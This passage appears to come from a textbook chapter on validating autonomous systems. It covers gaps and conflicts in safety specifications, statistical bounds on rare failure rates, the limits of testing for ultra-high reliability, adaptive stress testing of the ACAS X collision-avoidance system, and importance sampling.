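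A correct formula can also be too easy to satisfy. The emergency-brake rule holds in every rollout where nobody engages the brake, so a thousand passing rollouts may never test the brake. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this error false acceptance. Their example is a car that reaches a green light and drives through without changing speed, as a car that ignores traffic lights would also do.

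### Harms nobody wrote down

The verdict covers only the harms listed in the specification. If the only rule is to avoid collisions, the checker will pass a car that forces a cyclist off the road without hitting them.

Autonomous systems often come without a safety specification that a program can check. Zizyte's team tested more than 25 systems over ten years, and most had no such specification. Of the five proprietary systems they analysed in detail, only one did. They found 27 bugs in that system, including 22 that they caught only by checking safety rules such as speed limits and would have missed by looking for software crashes.

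For the other systems, the testers wrote their own rules based on documentation and normal behaviour. For instance, if a component normally sends a message at regular intervals, a gap three times longer than the longest normal one may indicate a fault. These rules also found bugs, so an incomplete specification is much better than none. The testers reported that one part of a proprietary robot could collide with another, but the developers didn't fix it. The collision later happened in use and damaged an end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of a robot's arm) beyond repair.

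Even a simple speed limit can miss violations if it is checked separately along each axis. In ArduPilot, a widely used drone autopilot, the drone's overall speed exceeded the limit while its speed along each axis stayed within it. With a limit of 10 m/s, for example, a drone moving at 8 m/s north and 8 m/s east passes both checks while flying at 11.3 m/s.

Each such discovery lets engineers add a rule, but they have no procedure for telling when the list is complete.

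### Rules that conflict

Rules in a longer list can also conflict. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) considers a car with one rule to stop for a second at a stop sign and another to stay above a minimum speed. If an engineer joins these rules with "and", every trajectory through the junction fails.

One solution is a *rulebook*, which ranks the rules by priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives each rule a violation score that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. To rank two trajectories, a program first compares the most important rule that each one breaks. If these rules have equal priority, the trajectory with the lower violation score is better. In an example from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two trajectories break rules of equal priority, with worst scores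 of 0.1 and 0.4, so the first is better. Lower-priority rules matter only if the scores are tied.

The ranking can include judgements about blame. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks avoiding collisions that the car causes above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes, so the car accepts the second kind to avoid the first. Not everyone will agree with that order, especially if the collision somebody else causes would be worse. Under a strict ranking, even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Engineers can soften this by tolerating small violations, but they then have to choose a threshold.

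A rulebook shows which of two trajectories is better, but to pass or fail a trajectory, someone still has to decide which violations are acceptable and in which circumstances.

### Failures no policy could have avoided

The Toyota Research Institute of North America argues in a set of slides that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement and needs an "unless" clause. Without one, a test can reject a car for a crash that no driver could have prevented. Li and colleagues call this false rejection. In the earlier studies from which they collected counts, other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 crashes produced by one testing tool, 10 of the 31 produced by another, and all 1,109 in a third study, which started the other vehicles at random positions and moved them at constant speed.

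However, a driver can be blameless without having been unable to avoid the crash. Careful drivers can often avoid a crash that someone else is causing, while a driver who was speeding may still be to blame even if they could not have avoided the crash in the final second.

A simple test of avoidability is whether the car could have braked in time. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places objects in a car's path and counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented it. With half a second's warning, 22% of cases in one set and 28% in another were unavoidable by this test. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² plus a margin of 1.5 m, and also counts a crash as avoidable if the car had 5 m of free space to one side. It checks only the last two seconds before impact.

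These choices can change the result. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has a stationary obstacle 28 m ahead and no room to swerve. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the crash is avoidable. The other calculation gives a stopping distance of about 32 m, which makes the crash unavoidable. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their numbers by judgement. They classed about 40% of crashes as avoidable in one setup and 80% in another, where the tested car followed a different speed policy.

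Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, replace the braking formula with a search for a solution. Their tool, AIProbe, works in three steps:

1. It generates varied environments and tasks. It divides the range of each setting, such as an obstacle's position, into equal bands and samples from every band.
2. A separate planner tries to solve each task in the simulator. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's policy or its model of the world.
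3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one of these, AIProbe records an *agent error*. If the planner finds that no solution exists, AIProbe records an *environment error*.

The planner estimates how many actions it needs from the distance to the goal, tries random action sequences of that length, and backs up when one leads to a failure.

Mehta and colleagues tested each original policy and versions they had deliberately damaged by removing information from the agent's inputs, giving the agent a poor reward, or both. The table shows averages per 10,000 tasks.

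| Domain | Solvable tasks | Environment errors | Agent errors, original | Agent errors, both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava (cross a grid without touching lava) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Cooperative navigation (three agents reach three places) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird (fly between pipes) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 |

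In the lava example, the original policy failed 68% of its tasks, but none of those tasks had a solution, so more training could not have raised its success rate.

Mehta and colleagues found that the damaged policies made fewer errors than the original in the aircraft domain because they flew faster and covered more distance, which kept them clear of the other aircraft. A lower error count therefore did not mean a better-designed agent. The study also reports the original policy's total failures as about 54 in one comparison and 483 in another, which is a reason for caution about the aircraft figures.

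In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, even with an hour and a half for each. Its "no solution" labels may also be unreliable. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit, it labelled 817 Flappy Bird tasks unsolvable. A breadth-first search, which tries short action sequences before longer ones, labelled only 20 unsolvable and ran out of time on 8,569.

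The method also requires a simulator that responds identically every time. Mehta and colleagues could not apply the method to a walking robot because the physics engine varied slightly between runs. They therefore could not tell how many of the robot's roughly 7,900 failures per 10,000 tasks were the robot's fault.

Calling a failure an agent error means that some sequence of actions would have avoided it, which is a demanding standard. The planner that searches for such a sequence can simulate one to the end, then go back and try another, but a car gets one attempt and cannot see behind a parked van. If a pedestrian runs out from behind the van, the planner can avoid a collision by braking before the pedestrian appears. To decide whether the car should have braked then too, a tester would have to compare it with a planner that receives only the car's observations.

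## How many rollouts support a claim about failure rates

Once a program can label each trajectory a pass or a fail, a tester can estimate the failure probability by counting. Suppose each rollout fails independently with the same unknown probability *p*. If *k* of *n* rollouts fail, the natural estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*. This method is called *direct sampling* because the tester draws starting states and disturbances directly from the distributions that describe real operation.

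The comparison with a coin holds only if the rollouts are independent and come from the same distributions. Suppose a tester takes 100 recorded traffic scenes and runs each one 100 times with different sensor noise. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scene, these 10,000 rollouts give little more information than running each scene once.

### Three collisions in 10,000 rollouts

*Policy Validation* tests the optimised aircraft policy by direct sampling, with 10,000 rollouts that each start 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. According to the text, the relative altitude starts between −10 and 10 m and the vertical rate between −200 and 200 m/s, but these ranges are almost certainly swapped. A figure later in the chapter shows altitudes of ±200 m and vertical rates of ±10 m/s, which are realistic. An aircraft climbing at 200 m/s would also gain about 8 km in 40 seconds, but the chapter's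 plot of miss distances stops at 1,000 m.

Three rollouts ended in a collision, so the estimate is 0.0003. The *standard error* measures how much this estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole experiment:

SE = √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*) = √(0.0003 × 0.9997/10,000) ≈ 0.000173,

where *p̂* is the estimate. The error looks tiny, but it is about 58% of the estimate itself. The running estimate jumped at each collision and then drifted down until the next one. The estimated chance of an advisory settled much sooner, because advisories are far more common than collisions.

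A common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from −0.000039 to 0.000639, but a probability cannot be negative. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a symmetric bell curve around the true rate. The distribution of a count of rare events is lopsided, because the count can't fall below zero but can be much higher than expected.

For rare failures, the standard error is roughly *p̂*/√*k*, where *k* is the number of failures observed, so the lower end of the interval is about *p̂*(1 − 1.96/√*k*). This is negative when the tester has seen one, two or three failures, regardless of the number of rollouts. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the system never fails, even after a single rollout.

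The *Clopper–Pearson interval* avoids both problems by using exact binomial probabilities. For 3 collisions in 10,000 rollouts, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing three or fewer collisions is 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5%. The interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.00088, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

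The 95% means that if many testers each ran 10,000 rollouts and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, point out that several popular alternatives, including the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, do not guarantee this.

### When no rollout fails

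The chance that *n* independent rollouts all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure probability that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a tester who sees no collisions in 10,000 rollouts can claim a failure probability below 0.0003. Claiming a probability below one in a million takes about 3 million rollouts without a failure.

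A system usually needs a failure probability well below the claimed limit to pass such a test. If its true failure probability is just under one in a million, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 3 million rollouts without a failure. If the probability is one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. A tester can make good systems more likely to pass by allowing some failures and running more rollouts. This table shows how many rollouts are needed to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is less than one in a million.

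| Failures seen | Rollouts needed | Observed failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 0.21 |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 0.39 |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 0.59 |
| 100 | 118 million | 0.85 |

The tester must choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans 3 million rollouts, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

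An upper limit is enough for a safety claim, but comparing designs or calculating risk takes an actual estimate. For rare failures, the relative error is about 1/√(*np*), one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means

*n* ≈ 100/*p*.

The aircraft policy would need about 330,000 rollouts. A system that fails once in a million rollouts would need 100 million. At a thousand rollouts per second, running 100 million takes a little over a day. At 13 minutes per rollout, the average for the CARLA runs described earlier, it would take one computer about 2,500 years. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed by making failures more frequent in simulation and correcting the estimate afterwards.

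### Adding prior belief

A Bayesian tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about *p* before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *k* failures in *n* rollouts, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The prior works as if the tester had already seen some failures and passes.

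Setting both parameters to 1 treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any rollouts. Three collisions in 10,000 rollouts then give a posterior mean of 4/10,002, or about 0.0004, and a 95% probability that *p* lies between about 0.00011 and 0.00088. This is a direct statement about where *p* probably lies, unlike a confidence interval, but it depends on accepting the prior.

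If the tester trusts the design and sets *b* to 100,000, which amounts to about 100,000 imagined passes, the same three collisions give an average of about 0.000036, 11 times lower. Most of the apparent safety comes from the prior, which the tester can check against the results. Under this prior, the chance of three or more collisions in 10,000 rollouts was about 1 in 1,300, so the result strongly suggests that the tester was overconfident.

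If no rollout fails, the results won't conflict with a confident prior, even if that prior was unjustified. The rarer the failures, the more the conclusion depends on the prior.

### Bounds that do not depend on the system's complexity

Testers may also want to limit a graded cost, such as the energy a robot uses or how far an object ends up from its target. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager give upper bounds for the average cost, two measures of the worst costs, and the failure probability. Their bound on the failure probability is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

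The bounds have the same form for two aircraft and for a robot hand with 20 joints, because each rollout produces a single number, its cost, and the simulator is in effect a random number generator. The bounds depend only on the number of rollouts, the confidence level and the observed costs, so the tester doesn't need to know the shape of the cost distribution.

One measure of the worst costs is the *value at risk*, the level that a chosen share of rollouts stay at or below. The tester needs at least 299 rollouts to use the highest observed cost as an upper bound on the 99% level with 95% confidence. As in the no-failure calculation, the chance that all 299 rollouts fall below the true level is at most 0.99<sup>299</sup>, which is just under 0.05. The other measure, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average cost of the rollouts beyond that level.

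Bounding the average cost also requires knowing the maximum possible cost. Suppose one rollout in 100,000 costs a billion and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 10,000, but there is a 90% chance that 10,000 rollouts will all cost nothing. Vincent and colleagues therefore replace the lowest observed costs with the maximum before averaging. For 10,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, this means replacing the lowest 1.2%.

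This protection makes the bound much looser. If a collision has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, the average cost is the collision probability. Three collisions in 10,000 rollouts then give an upper bound of 0.0125, compared with 0.00078 from the one-sided binomial bound. The binomial bound is the better choice when a tester only has passes and failures.

The guarantees assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness of the real system, including uncertainty about the starting state and physical constants, and that the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions never hold exactly, and derive wider bounds for a simulator that is wrong by a limited amount.

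They checked the bounds on three walking and swimming robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each bound used 100 rollouts and was supposed to hold 80% of the time. They recalculated each bound 1,000 times with fresh rollouts and compared the results with a reference value from 10,000 rollouts. All four kinds of bound held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were fairly tight, while those on the two averages were loose.

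In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to keep its body within a height range in at least 70% of rollouts. With ten rollouts and 80% confidence, the rule accepts a policy if it fails at most once. As intended, the rule seldom accepted policies that fell short, but it also rejects many good ones. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would pass this test only 38% of the time, and recognising it reliably would take more rollouts.

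### Picking the best of several policies

Engineers rarely test just one policy. They may train 20, test them all and keep the one with the best result, but that result is partly luck. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each tested on its own rollouts. The policy with the lowest bound is no better than the other 99, and its bound is probably too low.

If each of *m* bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the bound for the selected policy may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)<sup>*m*</sup>. For 20 policies at 95% confidence, this is 36%. To restore 95%, the tester must give each bound an error rate of

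1 − 0.95<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.0026

instead of 0.05. This costs less than one might expect. For policies that never fail, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so the tester needs twice as many rollouts per policy, not 20 times as many. If all the policies face the same random seeds, their results are no longer independent, and the tester divides the error rate by the number of policies instead. For 20 policies that gives 0.0025, which is hardly different.

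To test whether the correction matters in practice, Vincent and colleagues generated 20 plans for a simulated robot hand to turn an egg whose density and friction were uncertain. They ran each plan 30 times, chose the one with the lowest bound on its value at risk, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The uncorrected bound held less often than the stated 80%, while the corrected bound held at least that often.

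A tester can also choose a policy using one set of rollouts and then calculate the bound on its failure rate from a fresh set. The fresh results did not influence the choice, so the bound needs no correction for it.

### Stopping a comparison early

A tester who checks the results while comparing two policies, and stops as soon as one seems better, is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. With an ordinary 5% significance test, ten evenly spaced checks give about a 19% chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies. A *sequential test* lets the tester check after every rollout without raising the error rate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s.

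Suppose a tester wants to know whether policy B fails less often than policy A. The tester runs both policies on the same starting states and disturbances, and keeps a score:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Ignore encounters in which both policies pass or both fail.
3. If only A fails, multiply the score by 1.5. If only B fails, multiply it by 0.5.
4. If the score reaches 20, stop and conclude that B is better.

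The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1. If B is no better than A, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop at any time. If only A ever fails, the score reaches 20 after eight failures. If there have already been three encounters in which only B fails, it takes 13 in which only A fails.

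Large differences take fewer encounters to detect. If A collides in 3% of encounters and B almost never does, the test typically ends after about 270 encounters. If A collides in 3 of every 10,000 encounters and B in 1, and they never collide in the same encounter, the test takes about 60,000. The factors of 1.5 and 0.5 work well when A fails three times as often as B. Other factors that keep the game fair also control the error rate, but the test may take longer with them. The score may never reach 20, so the tester still needs to set a maximum number of rollouts. A score that stays below 20 does not show that the policies are equal.

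### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to the software that controls aircraft. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A reliable estimate would require more than one failure, and waiting for even one would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

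Engineers could try to predict a program's failure rate by extrapolating from the faults they have already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no knowledge of it. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

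*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the system will probably last a million only if they were already nearly that confident before testing.

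That belief could come from a good development process or a mathematical proof. But if a company's last ten projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same, which is well short of near-certainty. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description rather than the machine itself. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

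*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road tests. The US crash death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the no-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. The table shows this goal and two harder ones, each at 95% confidence. The times are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

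| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that a fleet is better than humans, if it is 20% better | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

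The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show this. These figures are minimums, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it changes over time.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would have to put all 10,000 cars on the road before it knew whether they were safe enough.

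Another option is to count something more common than deaths. Peter Bishop (2016), replying to the RAND report on a system safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and air bags will protect passengers whoever is driving. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works if automated cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes, but they might not be. A car that avoids nearly every minor collision but occasionally fails to brake for a pedestrian could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still cause more deaths.

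### Can simulation supply the missing miles?

Simulation removes much of the practical obstacle. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles take 11 million hours. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would finish in 46 days without putting anyone at risk. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. The same 10,000 simulators, running 100 times faster than real time, would take about four months.

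Not every system can be tested at such speeds. When Butler and Finelli considered faster testing, they noted that control software often uses its computer's full capacity. Checking whether an output is correct can also take longer than producing it. Detailed simulation is slow too. The slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) state that validating aircraft-level safety would take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.

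In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their original paper about 20 years later. They agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts now were whether the test equipment could be trusted and whether the program that judges each run was correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

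These doubts matter most when the claimed probability is very small. Suppose a simulator has shown a failure rate well below one in a billion per hour. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance, however, that it leaves out a hazard that would make the real system fail once every 100,000 hours. That possibility alone contributes

0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.00000001

failures per hour to the expected rate, or ten in a billion. More rollouts cannot reduce this figure, because none of them contains the hazard. To support the original claim, the tester would need to be far more than 99.9% sure that the simulator leaves out nothing of the kind.

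Few people could justify such confidence. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even intensive and expensive analyses of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. For a claim of one failure in a thousand, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same omission would hardly matter. A large number of rollouts is therefore most convincing as evidence for moderate failure rates.

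### Starting again after an update

A failure count applies to one version of a policy. If engineers fix a fault after 3 million rollouts, the new version has completed none. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse without limit. They see a long run of the new version without a failure as the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

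Older evidence can still be partly counted if the change is small. A Bayesian tester might treat 3 million earlier rollouts as 300,000, but the size of that discount is a matter of judgement. It is especially hard to choose for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight and affect behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

In simulation, the tester can rerun the same encounters with the same disturbances on both versions of the system and see which outcomes changed. The tester can then spot new failures even if the overall failure rate stays the same.

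### Tuning a policy to its own test

Reusing the same encounters is misleading when engineers also use them to improve the policy. Suppose a policy fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, so it fails in about 10 of the 10,000 encounters in a stored test set. The engineers add a rule for each of the 10. The policy now passes the whole set, and the no-failure formula gives a failure probability below 0.0003. If the rules help only in those exact encounters, the true probability is still about 0.001.

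The correction for picking the best policy handles this only if the engineers listed all the candidates in advance, but during development each new version depends on how the last one did. If the engineers learned only whether each version passed, 20 rounds of testing could lead to about a million different final versions. Allowing for all of them would raise the no-failure bound from 3/*n* to about 17/*n*. In practice, engineers also study the failed trajectories, so they could have built a practically unlimited number of versions, and no useful correction exists.

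The remedy is to keep the final test separate from development. If the simulator draws encounters at random, testers can run the finished policy on new seeds. If the policy fails and the engineers study the results, they need new seeds again for the next version. Recorded traffic is harder to replace, so testers have to set some recordings aside and use them sparingly.

New seeds protect against tuning to particular encounters, but a system can still be tuned to the simulator, for example by relying on simulated drivers who always make room for it.

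## Steering rollouts towards rare failures

If a policy fails once in a million rollouts, a tester who draws disturbances at random uses almost all the computing time on uneventful runs. The tester can instead choose the disturbances, and can do so freely if the goal is only to find examples of failures. To estimate the failure probability, the tester must correct for that choice afterwards.

### Search as optimisation

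For a given starting state, the disturbance sequence **x** determines the trajectory *f*(**x**), so falsification can accept any **x** that leads to a failure. Most-likely failure analysis is a constrained optimisation:

maximise *p*(**x**), subject to *f*(**x**) violating the specification.

Until a search finds a failure, pass/fail results don't show whether it is getting closer to one, so algorithms usually minimise a graded objective, such as robustness or the miss distance. A simple algorithm changes a few gusts, reruns the encounter and keeps the change if the aircraft came closer together. Corso and colleagues describe an objective that also accounts for probability. It equals the robustness if the trajectory passes and −*p*(**x**) if it fails. Minimising it leads first to a failure and then to more probable failures.

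General-purpose optimisers treat forty gusts as forty separate numbers and ignore how an early gust changes what a later one can do. Methods borrowed from robot path planning use the order of events. They grow a tree of reachable states by repeatedly picking a random target and extending the tree towards it from the nearest state. But they need access to the simulator's state and a measure of how close two states are. It is not obvious how to define that measure when a state combines metres, metres per second and the previous advisory.

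### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward. The learner plays against the agent by choosing a disturbance at every step. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- at the end of a run that failed, a fixed bonus (which may be zero);
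- at the end of a run that passed, a penalty equal to the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure gets the highest reward. The learner uses the miss distance to tell which of two passing runs came closer to failing.

The earlier four-second encounter shows how this works. Runs A and B are unchanged. In run C, every reading is correct, but a gust of −2 m/s² hits our aircraft in the first second. The bonus for a failure is zero.

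| Run | Outcome | Log probability | Final penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no disturbance | 52 m apart, pass | −2.8 | −52 | −54.8 |
| B: first reading 45 m too low | 46 m apart, collision | −7.4 | 0 | −7.4 |
| C: one downward gust | 46 m apart, collision | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |

The aircraft follows the same path in runs B and C, but C is about 50 times as probable. A falsification search could return either, whereas with this reward C has the higher total. If the miss distance were in kilometres, run A's total would be −2.9, which is higher than the total for either collision. The bonus for a failure has to be large enough to prevent this.

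Because Lee's team could control the simulator only through its random seeds, their learner chose a seed for each second instead of a disturbance. It used a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the seed sequences tried so far:

1. Reset the encounter to its starting state.
2. At each second, either draw a new seed or reuse an old one. When reusing, pick the seed with the best average reward so far, plus a bonus for seeds that the learner has rarely tried.
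3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the whole sequence if its total reward is the best so far.

The number of seeds allowed at each point grows slowly, to about 25 after 100 visits with the team's settings, so the learner has to return to promising seeds and build on them. It cannot directly select a stronger gust, because a seed's number has no relation to the disturbance it produces. Each new seed gives an ordinary draw from the disturbance model, and the learner makes progress by keeping the seeds that produce harmful disturbances.

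### The aircraft results

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied as a compiled program. Every aircraft in an encounter carried it. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed each advisory exactly, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The learner used the seeds to control how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. A near mid-air collision counted as a failure.

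Lee's team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, with 2,000 rollouts each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They also searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft converged on one point, with 1,000 rollouts each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25. When they used direct sampling on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, they found none.

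The search found a sequence of pilot behaviour that led to a near mid-air collision in 18 of the starting situations, but this 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate study that simulated about 6 million encounters without steering, a later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, the systems exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and all three aircraft were told to follow the same climb rate. They flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

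The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was to replace, did not. The learner ran both systems on the same seeds and earned a reward when ACAS X failed and a penalty when TCAS failed. The team kept the ten highest-reward runs from each of 2,700 starting situations. Among these 27,000 runs, ACAS X alone failed in 28, which came from 10 starting situations. When the team swapped the reward and penalty, TCAS alone failed in 39 runs, from 22 starting situations. These results agree with direct simulations in which ACAS X was safer, but they are weak evidence by themselves, because runs from the same starting situation are not independent and a search does not find failures in proportion to how often they occur.

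### What a search can prove

Replaying a failure proves that the simulated system can fail, but not that the real one would. In some of the simulated near mid-air collisions, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Real pilots are less likely to do this because they receive a traffic alert before the first advisory, but the simulator did not model the alerts' effect.

*Policy Validation* suggests playing back the most likely failure and judging whether it is worth worrying about. If it is, engineers can add stronger manoeuvres, change the penalties, compute the policy on a finer grid or decide not to deploy. If even the most likely failure is extremely implausible, they can have more confidence in the policy, provided the search did find the most likely one.

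The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are inconclusive. Perhaps no pilot behaviour could have caused a near mid-air collision from those starting states, or 2,000 rollouts were too few to find one that would. The 3/*n* bound for *n* rollouts without a failure does not apply, because it assumes independent draws from the disturbance model. A learner bases each run on earlier ones and may spend most of its rollouts refining a single near miss.

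A search that finds one failure also does not show how many others there are or how probable they are in total. Once the learner has found a failure, it looks for more probable versions of it and may never look for a different kind. In the four-second encounter, for example, a downward gust during second two would also cause a collision, with the same probability as run C, but a search may return only one of them.

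### Importance sampling

To estimate the total, write the failure probability as a sum over trajectories, where 1{τ fails} is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

*P*<sub>fail</sub> = Σ<sub>τ</sub> 1{τ fails} *p*(τ)

Now multiply and divide each term by *q*(τ), the probability of the same trajectory under a *proposal distribution* that makes failures more common:

*P*<sub>fail</sub> = Σ<sub>τ</sub> 1{τ fails} × [*p*(τ)/*q*(τ)] × *q*(τ)

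This is an average over trajectories drawn from the proposal *q*, so the tester draws *n* rollouts from *q*, weights each failure by *w* = *p*(τ)/*q*(τ), adds up the weights and divides by *n*. A failure that the proposal makes 50 times as common counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that can happen in operation.

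If the tester changes only the disturbances, the terms for the starting state, sensor, policy and environment are the same in *p*(τ) and *q*(τ). They cancel, as Delecki and colleagues show, and leave

*w*(τ) = ∏<sub>t</sub> *d*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>),

where *d* is again the disturbance model. The agent can therefore remain a black box.

In a small example, our aircraft starts at 39 m instead of 38 m, with no gusts. Over the four seconds, it collides if the first or second altitude reading is 45 m too low, and otherwise passes. Each reading is wrong with probability 0.01, so the failure probability is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> = 0.0199. The proposal makes each of these two readings wrong half the time.

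| Wrong readings | Probability in operation | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0396 | collision |
| Second only | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0396 | collision |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | collision |
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0.25 | 3.92 | pass |

Suppose eight rollouts give three collisions of the first kind in the table, two of the second, one of the third and two passes. The estimate is

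(5 × 0.0396 + 0.0004)/8 ≈ 0.025,

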